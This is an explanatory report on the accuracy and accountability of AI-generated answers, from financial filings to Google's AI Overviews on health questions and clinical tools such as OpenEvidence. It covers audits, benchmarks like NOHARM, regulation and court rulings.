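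The probe is still useful for deciding what to review. If a firm could check a fifth of Qwen3-8B's FinQA answers, choosing them with the probe would catch 45% of the errors, compared with 37% using the model's own true-or-false judgement and 20% choosing at random. For Llama-3.1-8B, however, the probe did no better than a combination of the ordinary signals.

The probe's advantage was largest for wrong calculations and wrong signs. It was smaller when the model had used the wrong inputs, as in the 13.6% margin. TAT-QA provided too little evidence to establish an advantage. A probe trained on one set of questions did considerably worse on the other, so a firm would need to train one on its own kind of question. It would also have to run the model itself, because companies that sell access to their models do not normally reveal the activations.

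### Rules for financial firms

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, released its latest annual oversight report on 9 December 2025. It has a separate section on generative AI and discusses AI agents for the first time, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The report creates no new legal obligations, as GRC Report's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Sharpens Focus on AI, Cyber Risk* notes, but it reminds firms that their existing duties still apply when they use AI. A brokerage is therefore still responsible for a wrong margin in its research, even if a model produced the error.

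FINRA found that firms most often use generative AI to summarise documents, including company filings, and extract information from them. According to McGuireWoods (2025), it suggests that firms test tools for accuracy and reliability, log their output and track which model produced it. DLA Piper (2025) adds that FINRA expects at least some human oversight or adapted quality control. Most of the specific measures are ones firms "may want to consider", so each firm has to decide how much checking is enough.

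FINRA also warns that an agent's multi-step reasoning can be hard to trace, and that general-purpose agents may lack the necessary industry knowledge. For a calculated figure, a useful log would record the filing, the table cells, the formula and the model version. A supervisor could then see that the 1,100 used to calculate a margin of 13.6% came from the wrong year, which a log of only the final answer would not show.

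The EU AI Act of 2024 sets stricter rules for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. In finance, these uses are assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices for their life or health insurance. Providers must make these systems suitably accurate and allow for human oversight. Guo and colleagues present FinGround as a way to meet these requirements, but a tool that only answers analysts' questions about company filings falls under neither financial category. It could if a lender used it to decide whether to give someone a loan.

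Guo and colleagues give the original Act's deadline for high-risk systems, August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027, so a lender or insurer should check the current text of the Act before relying on the earlier date.

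## Google's AI Overviews on health questions

Someone who types a health question into Google may get an AI-written answer without asking for one. Usually nobody reviews that answer, whereas a brokerage can log what its AI tools write and have a supervisor review it. A custom version of Google's Gemini model writes these AI Overviews from web pages, which it links to. Google reports that more than two billion people see the overviews. AI Overviews scored 70% in the Which? test, among the best scores, but a tool with a good average can still give some dangerous answers.

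### Pancreatic cancer and liver tests

In January 2026 the Guardian reported that it had run health searches and shown the resulting AI Overviews to charities, medical experts and patient groups. One overview told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists called this the opposite of standard advice and warned that it could increase patients' risk of dying, according to Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026). Search Engine Journal reports that Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK described the advice as "completely incorrect".

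The pancreas makes enzymes that digest fat. Pancreatic cancer often reduces the supply, so many patients lose weight. They need plenty of calories, and fat has more than twice as many per gram as sugar or protein. They often need enzyme capsules to help them absorb it. A patient who cuts out fat may become too weak for surgery or chemotherapy. Eating less fat is familiar advice for healthy people, so the patient would have little reason to question it.

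Other searches were for the normal range for liver blood tests. The overviews gave ranges without explaining that normal values depend on age, sex, ethnicity, medicines and existing conditions, according to Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*. Such answers could falsely reassure patients. Suppose a laboratory's upper limit for the liver enzyme ALT is 30 for men and 19 for women. A woman with a result of 25 who reads that anything up to 30 is normal might skip her follow-up appointment. If she has hepatitis B, she could also miss treatment, because the 2024 guideline's lower threshold applies only to patients whose ALT is above normal.

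Google replied that many of the examples came from incomplete screenshots and that the "vast majority" of overviews are factual and helpful. It later removed the overviews for two of the liver searches. The company would not discuss individual removals but said it acts when summaries lack context or break its policies, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*.

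The Guardian then found that slightly different searches, such as "lft reference range" (LFT means liver function test), still produced overviews. Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* reports that checks several hours later found none for any of the variations tried. Google may have widened the block, though it still offered to answer the same questions in AI Mode, its conversational search. Removing overviews one search at a time works only after somebody has noticed a bad answer. It also doesn't cover other blood tests, many of which have ranges that vary from person to person.

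### How a summary of real pages can mislead

*When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes between whether a cited source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's situation and what they intend to do. It argues that ordinary citations often show only that the source exists.

A page can give correct advice for a condition the reader doesn't have. Doctors sometimes recommend a low-fat diet for pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas. If an overview took its advice from a pancreatitis page, the advice would match the source but still endanger a cancer patient.

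A summary can also leave out when a number applies. A hospital's page might list separate normal ranges for men's and women's liver tests and tell readers to use the limits printed on their own results. An overview that copied only the men's range would still pass a check of whether its source supports it, because the number is correct and the source is good.

An overview that combines several pages can make a claim that appears in none of them. One page might explain that ACE inhibitors, a type of blood pressure drug, raise potassium, and another that people with kidney disease may need to limit potassium. An overview could conclude that kidney patients should never take ACE inhibitors, although doctors often prescribe them to protect the kidneys. Comparing the overview with its sources would catch this error, because neither page contains the conclusion.

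### Checking 98,020 claims

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, using queries in 19 categories from Google's lists of trending US searches. They saved each overview and the pages it cited. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of all searches but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

AI Overviews also appeared for 26.6% of the health searches. *heise online's Lawsuit against Google AI* had reported in 2025 that Google was limiting overviews on sensitive subjects such as medicine, sometimes to less than 1% of searches. The two figures come from different searches, but Google was clearly showing overviews for health questions in 2026.

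A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split each overview into single facts and reworded them so that each made sense alone. It then compared each fact with the full text of every page the overview cited and assigned it one of five labels.

| Label | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners*, as a cited page confirms |
| Supported in looser terms | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars should end at about 10:30 p.m., a time the pages give only for 2025 |
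| Cited pages disagree | 1.4% | A film came out in 2024, but one page gives 2023 |
| Contradicted | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon, but the pages describe a flyby |
| Not mentioned | 7.0% | A certain website sells Coachella tickets, but no cited page names it |

The last three rows add up to 11.0% of claims. Two human annotators checked 100 of the labels and agreed with 98. The two wrong labels both favoured Google. The 11.0% may still be too high, because the researchers did not collect the social media posts and videos that some overviews cited. If these posts and videos had supported every doubtful claim in those overviews, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather forecasts and school closures had also changed by the time the researchers saved the pages.

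About 11% of claims lacked support, but 58% of overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. The average overview contained 13 claims. If unsupported claims were spread at random, about 78% of overviews would have at least one, since the chance that all 13 claims are supported is 0.89¹³, or 22%. The unsupported claims are therefore concentrated in some overviews. In 205 of the 7,491 overviews that the researchers could check, fewer than half the claims had support.

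Health had the lowest rate of unsupported claims of any category, at 5.2%. With 13 claims per overview, that is still about two unsupported claims for every three overviews. But the result comes from only 74 health overviews, and they were generated for trending searches, which tend to follow the news. Few of those searches are likely to resemble a patient's question about a blood test.

The audit also tested only whether the cited pages supported each claim. A liver test range copied correctly from a page for men would count as clearly supported, even if the person searching was a woman, so the low rate for health is compatible with the Guardian's findings.

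### Judging the sources

Xu and colleagues judged source quality with an existing score that combines expert and public ratings of news websites' credibility. The score runs from 0 to 1, with Reuters at 1, the New York Times at 0.859 and Facebook at 0.407. Sites cited in the overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for all ordinary first-page results.

That advantage disappears near the top of the page, where people are most likely to click. On searches where both had credibility scores, the first ordinary result averaged 0.777 and the overview's sources averaged 0.740. So someone who skipped the overview and opened the top link would usually have reached a site at least as credible.

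These scores are a rough guide to medical quality. They cover only 60% of the links in overviews and rate whole websites, so an outdated article on a respected news site gets the same score as a current one. A simpler measure is the share of links to sites where anyone can post, such as Facebook or YouTube. That share was 10.7% in health overviews and 26.7% in ordinary health results.

Xu and colleagues found that the quality of an overview's sources was largely independent of whether those sources supported its claims. An overview could cite excellent pages and still add a claim that none of them contained, so better sources would not necessarily fix the unsupported claims.

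### Citations in medical answers

An earlier test, SourceCheckup, covered only medicine (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*). It used 400 pages each from the Mayo Clinic's patient website, UpToDate (a reference work for doctors) and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. GPT-4 wrote a question from each page, and five AI systems answered the questions with links to sources.

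GPT-4 then split the answers into statements and compared each statement with every linked page. A statement passed if at least one page supported it. On a sample of 284 statement-page pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three doctors 88% of the time.

Depending on the system, about 50% to 90% of answers contained at least one unsupported statement. Models without web access often invented links, and only 40% to 70% of their links worked. With web search, GPT-4's links worked, but about 30% of its statements had no support in the linked pages, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

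The drop from 30% in SourceCheckup to 11% in the later audit doesn't measure progress, because the tests differ too much. SourceCheckup used medical questions and asked for short answers, while the audit used trending searches and accepted looser support. When whole answers are counted instead, the overviews did slightly worse, probably in part because longer answers have more chances to fail.

A newer analysis measured accuracy and source support separately. The AI company Oumi tested overviews for the New York Times and found that 91% of answers were correct when Google used its Gemini 3 model. But the linked sources did not support 56% of those correct answers, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). A reader could therefore use the links to confirm only about 40 of every 100 answers. A patient who checked the links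 for a correct but unsupported answer might wrongly reject good advice, or learn to stop checking.

### Who answers for a false summary

If an overview makes a claim that no linked page contains, a person harmed by the claim cannot blame the page. A regional court in Munich considered this problem on 28 May in a case about two related publishers (LG München I, 2026). Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam" to the name of their online shop. The resulting overview began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It had confused the publishers with unrelated companies, and the first source it cited did not mention the publishers.

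German law normally exempts search engines from liability for pages they link to until they learn of an obvious violation, because they cannot realistically vet every page and people need them to find information on the web. The judges decided that neither reason applies to overviews, since Google can compare an overview with the pages behind it and people can search without one. The judges treated the text as Google's own statement because it had its own wording and structure and, above all, made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages.

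Google argued that users can follow the links and that they know not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a reader's ability to disprove a statement does not normally excuse whoever made it. It added that overviews would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

The judges were open to the idea that Google's duty to check begins only after a complaint. They didn't have to settle this, because the publishers had complained by email and again through Google's online form. The judges' temporary injunction bars Google from repeating most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach.

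In June Google announced that it would appeal the ruling, saying the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" rather than how overviews work in general, according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable*. A Berlin court had by then taken a different view from that ruling in a trademark case, LG Berlin II (2026). The court found that users understand overviews as summaries of other people's pages and that the search company only provides the technical framework, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026).

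The Munich reasoning would apply most directly to the invented rule about kidney patients and ACE inhibitors, because no page makes that claim. Google would have a stronger defence if an overview repeated a liver range that a linked page also gave without conditions.

In 2025, a Frankfurt court ruled on a lawsuit by a group of doctors over an AI Overview that wrongly described how surgeons perform a penis enlargement procedure. The judges accepted that false information in an overview could break competition law and that false health information posed a particular risk to the public. They still refused an injunction because they thought the rest of the overview made the error less serious for an average reader, heise online reports. They did not decide whether the text was Google's own statement.

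Businesses and doctors, not patients, brought these cases. The publishers needed to show that the overview was false and damaged their reputation. A patient would normally also have to prove that they relied on the overview and that it made them ill.

US law is less settled. The statute known as Section 230 protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, but it is unclear whether it covers text written by a platform's own AI. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. The eight allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

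OpenAI responded that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. Neither point addresses medical advice to adults. The states may avoid some of the difficulty of tracing a person's illness to a particular answer by challenging how OpenAI presented its product.

### Harm that leaves no record

*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is about that difficulty. When a doctor gives bad advice, the patient's chart usually contains a record of the visit. Doctors can also report harm from a drug, and regulators can look for patterns across thousands of reports. But a chatbot's answer is normally visible only to the user and the company. The user may also never connect a wrong answer with the harm that followed, because it reads as smoothly as a right one.

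In the bromide case, the doctors had been treating the man for days before they learned that he had used ChatGPT. In some retellings, including DeVerna and colleagues', he was following the chatbot's advice, but nobody can confirm or correct this without a record of the conversation.

Overviews can be even harder to reconstruct than chats, which users can often reopen. In the Munich case, Google disputed that the overviews had ever appeared, pleading that it had no knowledge of them. The publishers could prove they had because copies were attached to emails. By the time of the judgment, the same search produced different text. A patient who reads a reassuring overview has no reason to save a copy.

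The lack of records also makes the argument hard to test. DeVerna and colleagues show why harm could go unnoticed, but they cannot estimate how much there is. Claims that overviews are safe are hard to test for the same reason, and an absence of complaints is weak evidence for them because few people would know they had something to complain about.

They propose giving people the right to obtain their own health conversations with AI systems, and creating a reporting scheme like the one for drug side effects. They also want platforms to answer health questions only from sources vetted by professional medical societies, and lawmakers to extend doctors' malpractice liability to chatbots that give medical guidance. Using vetted sources would help avoid outdated or unreliable pages, but a summary could still leave out a condition that a good page attaches to its advice.

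A reporting scheme would work best for sudden, unusual harm such as bromide poisoning. It would probably miss the woman whose liver disease worsened after she skipped an appointment, because she and her doctor might not suspect the overview. To find cases like hers, researchers would have to study many real searches and what happened to the people who made them. DeVerna and colleagues therefore ask for independent access to the systems, with protection for users' health data. They report that compliance has fallen well short of European Union law, which already requires very large platforms to give researchers some access.

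## Reference tools built for doctors

DeVerna and colleagues want AI systems to answer health questions only from vetted sources. Several companies already offer doctors similar tools, which search medical literature, write an answer with a language model and link to the articles or guidelines the answer is based on.

OpenEvidence is the best known of these tools. It is free for US clinicians who have the identification number that the federal government issues to licensed providers. Advertising from drug and device companies pays for it, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). The company licenses articles from leading journals, including the New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA. Its library holds 35 million peer-reviewed publications, according to EMARKETER.

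UpToDate has a similar tool called Expert AI, and AMBOSS, Doximity and Glass Health also offer assistants for clinicians. In April 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, which adds citations, according to Vera Health, a competing vendor. Clinical tools and general chatbots are therefore no longer clearly distinct.

A tool with 35 million publications can answer more unusual questions than one limited to NICE's 300 guidelines, but it depends more on its search to find relevant passages. In the Yale study, only about a fifth of the retrieved passages were relevant, and OpenEvidence's corpus is larger than the library used there.

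### Who uses them and what the companies claim

A study in JAMA in October 2026 covered 950,000 US doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who had used OpenEvidence. The tool's monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. The clinicians submitted about 270 million queries in that time. Just over half concerned clinical decisions, particularly treatment, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis.

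According to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language summary of the study, 35% to 88% of questions fell outside the doctor's own field, depending on the specialty. These are the questions whose answers a doctor is least able to check from memory. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and JAMA's publisher licenses content to the company, according to the same summary.

OpenEvidence's own usage figures differ. The company said in a statement carried by MedBound Times' *OpenEvidence Milestone* that most practising US doctors use its tool daily, but Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, gives a company estimate that 40% of doctors use it at all.

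EMARKETER reports that the company also says its tool doesn't hallucinate and won't answer without concrete evidence. A systematic review of 11 studies, *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, found no fabricated citations, but it did find errors of interpretation in answers with accurate citations. Misreading a real paper can still produce a false or unsupported statement, so the company's claim is too strong.

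In July 2026 OpenEvidence added EvidenceGrade, which rates the quality of the literature in real time using GRADE, a standard framework for judging medical evidence (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI*). The rating should help a doctor distinguish a large trial from a weak study, but it might not show that an answer had left out a condition on the trial's findings.

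### How NOHARM measures harm

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested how dangerous such advice could be if a doctor followed it as written. They released a fully revised version in July 2026. Its 100 cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient. The researchers altered details to protect the patients' identities.

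For each case, they listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians from a panel of 29 then rated each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means the doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission. A rating of 3 or less means the doctor should not take it, so recommending it is an error of commission. Ratings of 9 and 1 mark severe errors, 8 and 2 moderate ones, and 7 and 3 mild ones. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians agreed.

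In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, suggested continuing treatment, with extra medication and a slower infusion. The researchers present GPT-5.5's answer as stronger and free of errors.

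They also gave each plan an overall score that weights mild, moderate and severe errors 1:8:24. Suppose a case has three appropriate actions, one at each level of severity. A plan that leaves out only the severe one covers 9 of the 33 points (27%), while a plan that leaves out only the mild one covers 32 (97%). The overall score combines this coverage with a similar measure of how many of the recommended actions were appropriate.

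Software built on Google's Gemini models compared the plans with the physicians' ratings. It agreed with the physicians about as closely as the physicians agreed with one another.

### What the test found

The main comparison covered 20 language models and four clinical tools that use retrieval. Severe errors were possible in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of those errors were omissions. A plan that recommended nothing would have had severe errors in 37% of cases, so the worst system cut the rate by a third and the best by more than nine-tenths.

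These percentages don't predict how often patients would come to harm. The cases were puzzling enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, and a doctor would normally apply some judgement to the plan. The grading software also often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which some doctors might not expect in a reply.

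The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates. As a group, they also had higher overall scores than the four best general models under every prompt the researchers tried. Asking for a complete answer helped the general models but made the clinical tools worse, probably because the clinical tools' developers had already given them detailed instructions. When the researchers changed irrelevant details of a case, the clinical tools' scores fell less than the general models' scores.

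An earlier version of NOHARM showed no such lead. PPC Land reported 11.8 severe errors per 100 cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.9 for AMBOSS's tool, LiSA. Both the systems and the benchmark have since changed, so the difference between the two versions' results doesn't measure how much the clinical tools improved.

Two other details make the current lead harder to interpret. The description of model access doesn't mention web search for the general models, so the clinical tools may have won partly because they could look things up. The researchers also entered about a tenth of the benchmark by hand into the products that clinicians use. Wherever they had both manual and automated scores, the manual ones were lower, though the two tests were run on different dates. A doctor may therefore get a worse answer than the benchmark suggests.

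Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in the rates of severe error among AMBOSS's tool, OpenEvidence, Doximity Ask and Glass Health, so their benchmark gives a hospital little reason to choose one of the four over another on safety. The companies present the results less cautiously. AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) ranks its own tool ahead of the other three, and Doximity says that its tool ranked first for safety.

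OpenEvidence (2026) announced that doctors in a Stanford-Harvard study chose it more often than all other AI chatbots combined. This apparently refers to the part of NOHARM in which doctors could use any resource they liked. Their choice shows that the product was popular but doesn't show whether it was safe.

### Doctors with and without AI

NOHARM also included a randomised trial with 101 US doctors, mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine. Each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 available and two with any resource they chose. Their plans scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI.

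Even with AI, the doctors scored below the leading models working alone. Those who used the GPT-5.4 assistant exchanged an average of only 1.8 rounds of messages with it per case, and they often left its good suggestions out of their plans. If they had included everything it recommended, they would have scored higher than they actually did, and higher than GPT-5.4.

This shows that access to good advice was not enough. Some doctors hardly used the assistant, and others read its suggestions without acting on them. It doesn't establish that a model is a better doctor, because the test rewards a written plan that covers every action on a list, and a busy doctor may not write down routine advice they would give in person.

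### When general models come out ahead

Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about clinical tools. They compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in a study submitted in December 2025 and published in Nature Medicine in June 2026.

Gemini scored 97.4% on licensing exam questions from MedQA, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The gap was wider on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of realistic health conversations, where GPT scored 88.0%, OpenEvidence 62.6% and UpToDate 61.3%.

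Peer reviewers objected that general models may have learned the answers to these public questions in training. The researchers then added 100 questions based on real queries from physicians. Twelve physicians rated the answers, three to each answer, without knowing which system had written them, and again rated the general models higher. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved, told Spichak that this was the most compelling part of the study, but that such ratings favour models that write fluently.

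OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It said that the authors had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Oermann stands by the results and says the authors disclosed their interests as the journal and institution required. UpToDate objected to the small sample and said others could not reproduce the study because the researchers had published only some of the 100 questions.

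*OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence announced in September 2026 that its Darwin model had achieved the first perfect score on MedQA. The company's own objection to MedQA also applies to this marketing. If a model can memorise the questions, a perfect score is weak evidence that Darwin gives better advice.

### When OpenEvidence comes out ahead

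*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which could search the web. The study used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence in one week in June 2026. For each question, a doctor in the relevant specialty compared two answers without knowing which systems had produced them, and either chose the better one or called them about equal.

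In a survey, doctors preferred OpenEvidence to every general model tested on accuracy, usefulness, source quality, ease of checking and completeness. On accuracy, they preferred it to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons, preferred GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and rated the two about equal in the rest. The authors are not affiliated with OpenEvidence, but the company ran the survey and paid the doctors who completed it. It emailed 12,000 doctors, and 149 completed the survey. About half had OpenEvidence accounts, and OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among those who did not.

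The ratings are also less exact than their names suggest. Doctors took a median of 127 seconds per comparison, which left little time to check two long answers against the literature, so the "accuracy" ratings were mostly specialists' impressions. OpenEvidence's largest lead was on source quality, but the doctors saw no citations in the main analysis and had to judge the sources from whatever the text mentioned, such as the name of a guideline.

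Answer length also mattered. Every system tended to win on accuracy when its answer was longer, and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83.4% of its comparisons. But the other two general models lost to OpenEvidence even though their answers were about as long, so length can't explain the whole result.

### Why the studies disagree

| | NYU study | Feng and colleagues | NOHARM |
|---|---|---|---|
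| Source of real cases or queries | A ChatGPT service for an organisation's staff | OpenEvidence | Consultations with Stanford specialists |
| Other questions | MedQA and HealthBench | HealthBench | None |
| Judges | AI models, and 12 physicians for real queries | 149 physicians | AI grader using physicians' ratings |
| General models could search | Not stated by Spichak | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Came out ahead | General models | OpenEvidence | Clinical tools |

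Feng and colleagues note that the real queries in the NYU study came from ChatGPT users, while those in their own study came from OpenEvidence users. Doctors may take different kinds of questions to each product, which could explain why each did better on questions from its own users.

Both studies used HealthBench. OpenEvidence lost heavily on it in the NYU study but won when Feng and colleagues' doctors compared the answers, though by a smaller margin than on its own users' questions. The questions alone therefore can't explain the disagreement. AI models graded the HealthBench answers in the NYU study, but that may not explain it either, because the AI judges that Feng and colleagues tried on real queries also tended to put OpenEvidence first. Newer versions of some of the products, or the use of direct comparisons instead of scores, could account for some of the difference.

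OpenEvidence also did worse in a small test by the developers of a rival research system. In *DeepER-Med* (2026), 11 experts reviewed answers to 100 medical questions and chose OpenEvidence's less often than the rival's. Such research questions may suit a slow, thorough search better than a quick reference tool.

A difference of a few points on an exam such as MedQA is weak evidence of which tool a doctor should use. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested ten models with Chinese-language questions. They scored 0.975 to 0.997 out of 1 on knowledge of guidelines, but only 0.182 to 0.447 on real laboratory scenarios. In those scenarios, they were fairly good at picking out the relevant facts about the patient (0.770) but poor at matching them to evidence (0.165).

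None of the three main comparisons scored whether answers were up to date. An outdated recommendation would lose marks for accuracy only if the judge or answer key reflected the change. A direct test could use recent revisions, such as the 2025 rules on stopping blood thinners before a spinal injection, and count how often each tool gave the old advice. That would be more informative than another exam for a product whose main selling point is access to current literature.

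### Better sources or a stronger model

The case for a clinical tool is that its developer can choose what it searches. A licensed library can include articles that an ordinary web search can't open and exclude the blog posts that helped spread bixonimania. References also let users trace a claim. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician, told Spichak that he gets better answers from OpenEvidence than from general models, partly for this reason, though he wouldn't follow all its recommendations.

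The case for a general model is that, besides reading the right article, the model has to notice which of the patient's conditions matter and work out what follows. Ghassemi says that large general models often outperform smaller specialised ones once they can take in material from the field. The Yale team tested the same model with and without retrieval and found that extra passages can make a strong model perform worse.

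Both arguments can be right for different questions. Adam Rodman, a doctor and one of NOHARM's senior authors, uses OpenEvidence to look up something simple, such as a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case. A dose is a fact that may change. Difficult cases depend more on reasoning, though the answer can still depend on a recent guideline.

The product comparisons can't show how much the licensed sources contribute, because the products also differ in their models, search methods and instructions. To isolate the effect of the sources, a developer would have to run the same model with the same instructions twice, once with the licensed sources and once with open web search.

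### What the FDA asks of decision support

US law exempts some software for doctors from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the software must let a doctor "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that the doctor doesn't rely mainly on them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets this condition in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it issued on 29 January 2026. The guidance is not binding, and developers can meet the condition in other ways.

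The FDA recommends that developers state in plain language who the software is for, what patient information it needs, and how they built and tested it. The output should point out missing patient data. Developers should also identify their sources, for example by giving a guideline's date or version. A doctor reading an answer about hepatitis B could then notice if it cited the WHO's 2015 guideline instead of the 2024 one.

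For drug information, the FDA says developers should keep sources up to date, display them prominently and give users a way to reach the current version. It also warns against overloading doctors with information, and suggests putting what matters most to the decision first.

Software intended for urgent decisions does not meet the condition, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review note that "time-critical" could cover many health care settings. A doctor may ask the same reference tool about a routine check-up and then about a patient who is bleeding heavily, but would have time to read a guideline only in the first case.

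The exemption is also limited to software for health professionals. Software that gives recommendations to patients counts as a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules for some of these products.

The condition concerns what the software enables a doctor to do. A tool could provide dated sources and a clear explanation, and the doctor could still act on the first sentence without opening any of the sources.

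### Whether doctors check the sources

The FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. It can lead a doctor to follow wrong advice, or to overlook something because the software didn't mention it. The second error is a particular concern because most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, which citations do little to reveal.

According to the French summary *OpenEvidence*, an editorial published with the JAMA study warns that a reference doesn't guarantee that the tool interpreted the source correctly or that the source applies to the patient.

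There is little evidence about what doctors do with citations. Neither Feng and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues report how often doctors opened a cited source. Feng and colleagues showed a randomly chosen third of their doctors the citations as well as the text, and OpenEvidence still came first. But because the doctors were choosing between two answers, the comparison would not show whether citations made them trust both more.

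The review of 11 OpenEvidence studies found that the tool often reinforced doctors' decisions rather than changing them. The doctors may usually have been right, or they may have found support for what they already intended to do. In the NOHARM trial, by contrast, doctors ignored good suggestions, but they were using GPT-5.4 in a plain chat window, so we can learn little about citations from the result.

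A better test would give doctors answers containing a planted error, include citations for only some of the doctors, and record who opened the source and who caught the error. It could also vary what the link opens. The financial analysts who tried FinGround could check a cited table cell in seconds, but a doctor sent to a whole journal article may have to read several pages between patients to find the relevant sentence.
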